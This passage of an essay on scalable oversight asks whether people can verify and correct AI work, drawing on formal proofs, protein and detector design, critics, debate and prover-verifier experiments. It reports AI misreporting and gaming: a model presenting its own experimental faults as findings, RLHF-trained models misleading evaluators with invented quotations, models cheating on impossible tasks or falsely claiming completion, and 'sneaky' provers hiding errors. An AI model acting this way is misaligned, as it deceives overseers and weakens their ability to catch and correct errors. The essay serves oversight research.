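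The practical gain is negligible. With a million numbers, the lower exponent by itself would save about 1% of the steps, and more complicated methods usually have higher fixed overhead. But researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems could not be solved much faster, and those arguments have now lost their support. The improvement is too small to confirm by timing a program, so confirming it required a proof.

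According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model found the original proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. Another paper from the same month, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), also simplifies the argument.

Simplifying a proof requires working out which parts are unnecessary, and strengthening it requires getting a result that the model hadn't supplied. Of the three results, this one provides the best evidence of reproduction. The evidence would be conclusive if the two authors had simplified and strengthened the proof entirely without AI. They were also unusually well prepared. Vassilevska Williams had spent years studying how other problems depend on these hypotheses.

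How far people got with each proof seems to have depended heavily on its length and how familiar its ideas were. They also had less time with the Riemann proof, which was ten days old at the end of November.

### An attack on a signature scheme

Some outputs outside pure mathematics can be checked too. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Halving the strength of a key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would reduce the number of steps to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew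 it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

The designers took a day to accept an attack that reviewers had missed for two years. Such attacks are often much easier to check than to find, because the scheme's own test shows whether a forged signature works. When an attack is too slow to try on full-size keys, experts can try it on smaller ones and check the calculation of how much more computation larger keys require.

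The withdrawal is evidence of appreciation, but it doesn't show that the designers could find a similar attack on another scheme or repair HAWK. They didn't need to do either. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it caused little disruption. It would have been much harder to withdraw a scheme that banks already relied on.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that checking is not enough, because a proof must also be intelligible and mathematicians must be able to share it with one another. In their view, proofs are special because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can go back and check the proof.

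Other mathematicians have similar doubts. Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A year before Alpöge's announcement, Jordan Ellenberg said that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof, and that he wouldn't care that it existed. Cutts quotes this remark and replies that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable way to check proofs would have to accept that proof too.

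Cutts is right on the question of truth. Trusting Lean is also different from trusting an authority, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. They still have to trust the checking programs, but several teams wrote these independently and anyone can inspect them. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that mathematicians routinely rely on tools from areas they don't know well. A readable argument can also be wrong. OpenAI has retracted three papers from its October release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

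De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive about what certification leaves out, which matters more than whether the Lean code counts as a proof. A mathematician who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true can use it in other proofs, as many already did by assuming it. But they can't adapt the argument to a new problem, because they don't know which ideas it depends on.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) makes a similar case without disputing that formal verification settles correctness. Tao divides problem-solving into stages of finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, absorbing it into other mathematicians' work, and fitting the result into the standard theory, often with a better proof than the first. AI speeds up the early stages most, so verified proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit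 for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and reworking results.

Tao also suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. But holding it back until someone could give such a talk would have delayed the shorter version and the guides. It seems better to publish such a proof and say openly that nobody understands it yet.

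A talk is an imperfect test even of the appreciation the rule requires, since a speaker can memorize it. Unexpected questions from the audience would test more. Tao also warns that AI can make an explanation too smooth. In a paper written by a human, readers can tell which steps are hard from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. A text that presents hard and routine steps in the same way may be easy to read but difficult to learn from.

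An explanation may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI had translated the written proof into Lean, and they found that the formal proof didn't correspond to the written one. They also show that, in general, resolving the ambiguities in a mathematical text is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their examples are more worrying than this theorem, which concerns the worst case and so implies little about any particular paper.

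A mismatch like this doesn't invalidate the formal theorem, but a reader who follows the written proof may not learn why the theorem holds. People studying the Riemann proof through AI-written guides run the same risk. Links from each step to the Lean code, as in Naskręcki's map, make a mismatch easier to find.

### Error-spotting when a checker exists

In most kinds of oversight, a person who can't do the task has to judge the output directly, and people disagree about how much easier that is than doing the task. A proof checker largely removes this difficulty for formal proofs. It catches practically every invalid step, raises few false alarms and, unlike a human reviewer, doesn't get tired. When older copies of con-leche and con-ron couldn't process one definition in the Riemann proof, they returned no verdict instead of rejecting the proof, and a newer version of con-leche accepted it.

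People still have to spot errors in the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the checker. These errors matter more than most because the kernel won't catch them. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to examine a one-line statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. The classification of finite simple groups requires reading thousands of lines that perhaps nobody has read carefully.

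A checker can also help people find errors in ordinary written proofs. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a rival proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long and written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, working with AI coding agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may have been slips the author could repair. The fatal problem was that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove. Finding false statements was not enough, because somebody also had to work out which problem was fatal.

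Most decisions have no such checker. To build one, people first have to agree on exactly what counts as a correct answer, which can be laborious even for mathematicians. Buzzard notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, currently needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For many questions, such as whether a definition is fruitful or a conjecture is worth a decade of someone's time, there is no agreed description of a correct answer, so no program can certify one.

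Describing a problem exactly doesn't always make a proof practical, either. The rules of Go define precisely which moves preserve a win, but in most positions a complete proof would be impossibly long. Other decisions depend on facts that no proof can supply. A bank could write its lending policy as a formal rule and prove that its software always follows it, but the proof wouldn't show whether approved borrowers would repay.

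## What does experimental science show, where no proof can be checked?

Nobody can prove that a new protein will bind to its target or that a new detector will pick up a signal. Scientists have to build it and measure it, or run a simulation that may omit something important. AI systems now design both proteins and detectors, and some also run experiments and interpret the results. Scientists may be able to explain an output, extend it, predict the next one, or reject a bad one before testing it.

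### Fifty detector designs, three explanations

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space that stretches distances in one direction while shrinking them in another. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects these waves by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two four-kilometre arms, and comparing the light that comes back. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a computer to search for better ways to arrange the lasers and mirrors in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025).

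Ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one at a time. The team therefore built a single adjustable template, a grid of beam splitters with four mirrors around each. Making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it, so gradual changes to the settings can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings.

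Their search program, Urania, began with thousands of starting points, many of them random. It ran 1,000 searches in parallel, each adjusting the settings in whatever direction improved the score. It returned most often to the designs that scored best, and it removed parts that made no difference. The scores came from Finesse, an open-source simulator of this kind of instrument, which compared the detector's noise with its response to a gravitational wave at each of 100 frequencies. Designs lost points if they put too much laser power through a component. The search took about 1.5 million processor hours, or roughly 170 years on one processor.

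For a fair comparison, Krenn and colleagues tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned next-generation LIGO detector, to each kind of signal. Urania found 50 designs better than the tuned Voyager, or 59 if you add up the paper's breakdown. For signals from just after two neutron stars merge, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that can detect signals from 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times as much space.

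The team explained three of the designs in detail. LIGO feeds one laser through a beam splitter into both arms, but most of the designs they examined feed each arm with its own weaker laser and use the splitter only where the arms meet. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light can cancel at one exit while the signals from the two arms add up.

This is clearly appreciation, and the physicists went a little further, because they understood the trick well enough to find another way of doing it. Keeping two lasers so precisely in step may be too hard with current technology, so they proposed splitting one laser and steering the halves to the arms. Someone who has read the paper could also predict that Urania's next design will probably feed the arms separately, but couldn't predict the rest of the layout. To test reproduction, the physicists could try to design a detector without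 Urania's help for a range of frequencies Urania hasn't searched.

The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. To get a simpler version they could explain, the team gave up half of the original's sensitivity. If that loss is the same at every frequency, the simpler version would detect only about an eighth as many mergers.

### What the simulator left out

Running Finesse on a finished design is much easier than finding the design. The designs are checkable in that sense, like a formal proof, but the check covers only what the simulator and the score include. Krenn and colleagues describe two cases where this check wasn't enough.

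When Finesse tested fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks in their response at exactly those frequencies. Such a detector would get an excellent score but miss most real signals. Testing more frequencies fixed the problem.

The other flaw involved heat, which makes the coatings on a detector's mirrors jitter. The main search didn't count this noise. After simplifying their chosen designs, the physicists realised that the noise would be far too high in those where light bounces between mirrors very close together. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam that averages out more of the jitter, and optimised the designs again.

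The physicists needed a computer to find these designs, but they spotted a serious error in them before anyone built anything. They could do this because the error was in what they had asked for, and they knew the physics that the score left out. The grandmaster who objected to AlphaZero's drawing move had a similar advantage. Simplifying the designs may also have helped. Krenn and colleagues say that controllability and tolerance to lost light still need detailed study. An error in either might be harder to see on paper.

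### Could experts have picked the failed proteins?

Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes an attempt to design small proteins that do this. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins, with the intended binding sites marked, and wrote code to design shapes that would fit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that specialised models did the rest of the design work. SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, the building blocks of each protein, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 screened the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava then made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding.

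Nobody seems to have asked experts to pick out the 287 failures beforehand. That would have been hard, because all 287 had passed the screen by Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, so the experts would have had to notice something that two specialised models had not detected.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to score them, since someone who rejected every design would be right 89% of the time. Suppose an expert rejected 80% of the failures and mistakenly rejected 10% of the designs that bind. Onava would have had to test only about 89 designs, and more than a third of them would have worked. An overseer with the same error rates did harm in the earlier example, where the system was right 98% of the time. Here the expert would be very useful, because most designs fail and losing three or four good ones would matter little.

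The test would also have to compare designs for the same target. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. An expert who knew that IL-17A was the easier target could score well without being able to tell a good design from a bad one.

Experts might find it easier to predict which kinds of task will go well. In other trials, GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for proteins that already had a suitable shape. The table combines figures from Faisal and from 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*.

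| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for small proteins that bind MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| The same for VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| The same for PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| Redesigned antibody sequences for IL-4Rα | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned antibody fragments for PD-1 or PD-L1 | 272 | 179 | 66% |

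Redesigning a known binder usually worked more often than inventing one, as most people would expect. For small proteins that bind PD-1, though, it worked hardly better than starting from nothing. Even with a correct forecast for a whole group, a lab would know only how many designs to order, not which ones to leave out.

A model's reasons for a design may not help much with that either. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes how, for the target IL-7Rα, the model first proposed ways the two proteins might interact, then wrote code to search for shapes that would support them. A biologist could follow this and find it sensible, but only three designs for that target bound. If each target had a similar share of the 322 designs, about 95% of those for IL-7Rα failed.

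凤凰网 notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 354 of 1,320 proteins designed by Anthropic's Claude, or 27%, bound to their targets. Claude designed them by operating existing specialised models. The targets differed from those in the RFdiffusion paper, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems. These results don't come from a superhuman designer, but biologists already rely on software to design such proteins, and they would struggle to judge its output by comparing it with something they had made by hand.

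Biologists don't always understand the discoveries they make without computers, either. In 1987, researchers in Japan reported unusual repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium. Others found similar repeats in many more microbes and named them CRISPR, a name now familiar from gene editing. An experiment first showed in 2007 that the repeats help bacteria defend themselves against viruses. For 20 years, people could produce such results without being able to explain them, which is another case where the grades of understanding don't come in a fixed order.

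### Grading work that people still do better

The best recent evidence of people finding faults in AI research comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models in November 2026 on tasks from its own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

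In the previous round, the graders had no answer key but still caught a flaw in the setup of an experiment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

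This is good evidence that people can spot models' errors when they still do the work better than the models. Epoch's staff can compare a model's output with what they would have done themselves, but that comparison stops helping once the model does the work better than they would. Someone who grades superhuman work against the best human work may also fault it for being different, as commentators did with AlphaGo's move 37.

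Epoch's test can't show what happens at that point, because tasks are removed once models do them well enough. The October round covered work from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try. Removing such tasks makes sense when the aim is to see what AI can't yet do, but for oversight they would be the most interesting ones to keep, with some errors planted to test whether staff still notice them. More tasks may soon qualify for removal. The top score in October was 65%, up 17 points in about a month if the two rounds are comparable.

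Graders can also catch a smaller share of a model's errors without getting any worse at grading. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and graders catch 80. Developers fix 72 of those 80 and none of the 20 that graders missed. The next version makes 28 errors and graders catch 8 of them, so their catch rate falls from 80% to 29%. In real training, a fix may also remove errors nobody reported. But as long as developers decide what to fix based on people's reports, the errors that survive will mostly be ones people don't see.

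People should remain able to spot some kinds of errors for longer than others. Noticing that 22% of runs came back empty mostly requires someone to look, and the same check would work on a much better researcher's experiments. Judging whether an experiment was worth running will probably become difficult much sooner.

### Is it enough to test everything?

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn more broadly that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They start from a finding in psychology that people easily mistake knowledge they can access for knowledge they possess. A scientist with an accurate model of a phenomenon may therefore feel that they understand the phenomenon itself, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory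 depth. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their tools. And they may treat the tools as objective, although the tools reflect their builders' choices and their training data. If most laboratories adopt the same tools, there will be fewer people who work differently and might notice what is missing.

Messeri and Crockett didn't measure how much scientists using AI overestimate their own understanding. The detector designs illustrate the second illusion. Urania searched about 100 million layouts, but all of them fitted one template and used standard kinds of light and measurement. Krenn and colleagues say this openly and suggest going beyond it, but someone who heard only the number might assume that Urania had tried everything. The same project is more reassuring on explanatory depth, because its collection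 has 50 designs and only three detailed explanations, which makes it fairly clear how much remains to be explained.

One reply to Messeri and Crockett is that experiments catch errors whether or not anyone understands the thing being tested. Onava's measurements identified 287 failed proteins without a theory of why any of them failed. Medicine has long worked this way too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

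The reply holds only when a lab can easily test many designs and discard the failures. With a success rate of 10.9%, a lab that tests 30 designs has about a 97% chance of finding at least one that binds, if the designs succeed or fail independently. A lab that can test only one has an 89% chance of failing. Gravitational-wave detectors are closer to the second case, because each takes years to build. Physicists have to find most of a design's faults before construction, so they need either to understand the design or to have a simulator they can trust.

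Experiments can also do harm. Laboratory binding tests don't endanger patients, but they leave important questions unanswered. 羅 points out that nobody has yet established whether OpenAI's proteins bind only to their targets, remain stable, have a useful biological effect or are safe as treatments. Learning whether a drug is safe eventually means giving it to people, and by the time an error is found at that stage, a patient has already been harmed, perhaps irreversibly.

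Someone also has to understand the experiment. In Anthropic's protein trial, one of the 16 targets gave no usable measurement because the protein clumped together, as Vonk explains. A person who knew nothing about the test might have counted every design for that target as a failure. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it mistook a fault in its own setup for a fact about other models. It had run the experiment and interpreted the result, so the error would have gone uncorrected if nobody at Epoch had checked why the answers were missing.

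## Can help from other AI systems turn appreciation into the ability to correct?

As AI systems take on harder work, people without help will miss more mistakes like the one Epoch's staff caught. The obvious remedy is a second AI that explains, criticises or checks the first one's output. Experiments suggest that this works when the second AI gives people something small enough to check themselves. When it mainly tells them what to conclude, they tend to agree with it more, even where it is wrong.

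### Explanations that a reader can check

An explanation starts from an answer and gives reasons for it. A reader who follows those reasons appreciates a good answer, but may have exactly the same experience with a bad one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that no other path exists. The value of a drawn path also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest,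 drawing the path to one of them proves little, and the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

Highlighted text shows the same contrast. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. But suppose the AI says that a film review is favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, when the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will find the explanation sensible and accept a wrong answer.

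If people can check an AI's answers perfectly, even a very poor AI is useful. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could use an AI that is right 10% of the time. They would accept its correct answers and work out the rest themselves, so they would be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies, including the apartment experiments. By their classification, the explanations allowed checking in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the studies. They classified one experiment on questions about long texts as not allowing checking and a similar one as allowing it, apparently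 because people in the second could ask the AI follow-up questions. The theory would be more convincing if someone classified the explanations before running the experiments.

### What happens when people's approval is the target

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, this training rewards both.

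Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the people who check the answers. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The team recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

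Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many outputs were correct. The evaluators also missed more errors. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on ratings of such answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
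| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort on the later outputs. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and they wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. But training had made the model's errors harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the wrong programs now often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

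The experiment had serious flaws, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they looked less closely at the programming task, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problems.

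Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in practice, and that hiding the story imitated human raters who have no time to read it. That reasonably describes some raters, but the published paper had presented its setup as ordinary training. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, but better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer. The corrected version also fits Fok and Weld's theory, since the model learned to answer correctly once both it and its judge could read the story.

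*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, while misleading language became more frequent. On political questions, for example, weasel words increased by about 10%.

AI systems can also persuade people very effectively when that is their task. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study doesn't measure how well AI can hide a fault from someone who is trying to check its answer, which is a different task from canvassing. But the results do mean that an overseer who finds an AI's explanation convincing has only weak evidence that it is correct.

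*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to plans for AI systems to do alignment research. Training on people's judgements removes the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors "will resemble those that humans do not spot". The same selection occurred with the graders whose catch rate fell from 80% to 29%. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some errors that no human researcher would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Anyone who noticed the name could fix it in seconds, but a reviewer used to human work might not look for such an error.

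The paper's evidence about current models is less worrying than its argument. It cites one test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. Evaluators caught these cases, so they show that models make such errors but not that people miss them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better test, in which one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another tries to find them with AI help.

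### AI critics

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's output and describes them to a person. A good critic can make a hard-to-spot error easy to spot. The person can check whether line 40 fails when the list is empty, instead of whether the whole program is correct. Similarly, a chess player who would never have found the stalemate can see it at once when someone points out that Black's rook can go to c4.

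*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI built to criticize computer code. To get examples with known errors, OpenAI paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as a reviewer would. It trained CriticGPT on people's ratings of the model's criticisms. CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, people preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

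CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it found alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. That is valuable, because removing false alarms mattered much more in the earlier overruling calculation than catching a few extra errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, still count the result as a disappointment because the human-AI team didn't beat the AI alone.

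A person can check the faults that a critic reports but not the ones it misses, so a review that finds no faults is harder to interpret. The critic may have the same blind spots as the system it reviews. KataGo, Leela Zero and the vision transformer all lost to ring attacks, so if one of them had reviewed another's moves, it would probably have approved the ones that lost the ring.

### Debate before a human judge

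A critic's report is one-sided, and nobody challenges it if it is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Each system is rewarded for winning, so if one lies, the other has a reason to expose the lie and can point to the exact step the judge should check. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

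Debate has worked best when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), human debaters had read a story and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The models had to support their claims with quotations, and a program checked these against the story so that a judge could be sure a quotation was real.

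That is a large gain, but overseeing a superhuman system doesn't usually involve a hidden text. Everyone in Seoul could see the whole Go board but lacked AlphaGo's judgement, and debate is less good at making up for that. Kenton and colleagues tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weak language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, though, it clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the text, and the results were mixed on mathematics, programming and logic.

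Jain and colleagues tested a very short form of debate on people checking facts. The people read one AI-written case that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, with no replies from either side. They did about as well as they did without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, and may have ignored the arguments. Without replies, the debaters couldn't expose each other's mistakes, so this isn't a fair test of debate in general.

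### Deception Chess

In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong organised two chess games to test whether someone can use expert advice without being able to tell which experts are honest. Yudkowsky had suggested the idea. In each game, a weak player faced a computer set to a level that should have beaten them, while three stronger players gave advice in a group chat. One adviser wanted the weak player to win, and the other two secretly wanted a loss. None of them could use an engine.

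The weak player won the first game. The dishonest advisers had mostly suggested good moves early on to gain trust, and the computer later made several simple mistakes. But the player hadn't worked out whom to trust, and ended the game 70% sure that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. This liar had earlier warned that a queen move recommended by the honest adviser was a trap, which was correct according to a chess engine. Later, the honest adviser proposed giving up material to reach a simple winning ending, but the others found that suspicious and the player chose something else.

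In the second game, much stronger advisers guided a beginner playing Black, and the result was decisive. The beginner was doing well when a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook in the corner with a knight. The honest adviser called the capture a terrible blunder, but the beginner was short of time and played it at once. White's queen was already attacking Black's queen and took it on the next move. The beginner said afterwards that they had been sure the honest adviser was lying.

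The organiser worried that a bigger gap in skill had helped the liars. With a beginner, the honest adviser couldn't explain lines more than a move or two deep and had to appeal to general principles, which the liars could do just as well. That may explain much of the game, but not the decisive mistake, because the refutation was one move long and a beginner who took a minute to look could have seen it. Time pressure probably mattered more for that mistake. The beginner also got confused by chess notation and didn't know that there were two liars.

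Two games are too few to show how often honest advice wins, and the players changed too many things between the games to isolate the effect of skill. The first game shows that a good result is poor evidence of good oversight, since the player won while trusting a dishonest adviser. More games would be easy to run now, with language models as advisers and engines to grade every suggestion. Asking the player to judge single moves would prevent the opponent's mistakes from making up for the player's bad decisions.

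### When nobody can find the error

Debate depends on the honest side being able to find the flaw in the other side's argument. In 2020, after trying out debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described cases where it can't, and called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose a debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. The rules let the opponent choose one step for the judge to examine. A random guess finds the flaw 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step and has no reason to reject the argument. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, and can simply produce long arguments until one looks good at every step. This resembles Wentworth's example of the product with 100 parts, in which no worker can tell whose part failed.

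The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because many true conclusions require long arguments. The judge also can't rely on the opponent saying "I'm sure there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They gave the two debaters different jobs.

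1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the false one.
3. The prover chooses one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

In the 100-step example, the estimator might give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the prover hasn't established its conclusion. To do better, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it doesn't know where the flaw is, so it can't reliably choose which estimate to challenge. The estimator therefore no longer loses for failing to find an error that the prover can't find either.

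This protection may also cause a prover with a sound 100-step argument to fail, because the prover can't show that an estimate of 99% for each step is slightly too low. With an estimate of 99.9% for each step, the argument as a whole would have come out at 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee applies only to stable arguments, meaning those where small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. They proved it for idealised debaters, and a proof can't show whether people would judge the final claims correctly. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

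Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps fail independently. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who helped to invent both kinds of debate, think that correlated failures are a major obstacle for safety research. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%. A judge who sees each paper debated separately can still end up far too confident. Some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, will also remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree.

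### Answers written for a weaker checker

Critics and debaters help a person evaluate an existing answer. Developers can also train the system to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

The researchers first found that training a strong model only to get correct answers made its working harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked it. The researchers then added a much weaker model, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The strong model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a "helpful prover", and for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a "sneaky prover". The researchers then trained the verifier on the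 new solutions and repeated the cycle several times.

The verifier became harder to fool, and people became more accurate when they checked the helpful prover's solutions. This is encouraging because no person had taken part in the training. Writing for a weak model also made the solutions clearer to people. However, a model trained for correctness alone solved more problems.

As training went on, people became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions. A solution written to satisfy a checker can hide errors as well as reveal them, and the reward for correctness kept the helpful prover from hiding them. The team could give that reward because the problems came with an answer key. There may be no key for a task that no person can do, and without one developers can't be sure which of the two provers they are training. Lean proofs avoid this difficulty because practically no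 wrong proof can satisfy the kernel that checks them.

### Do people keep making their own corrections?

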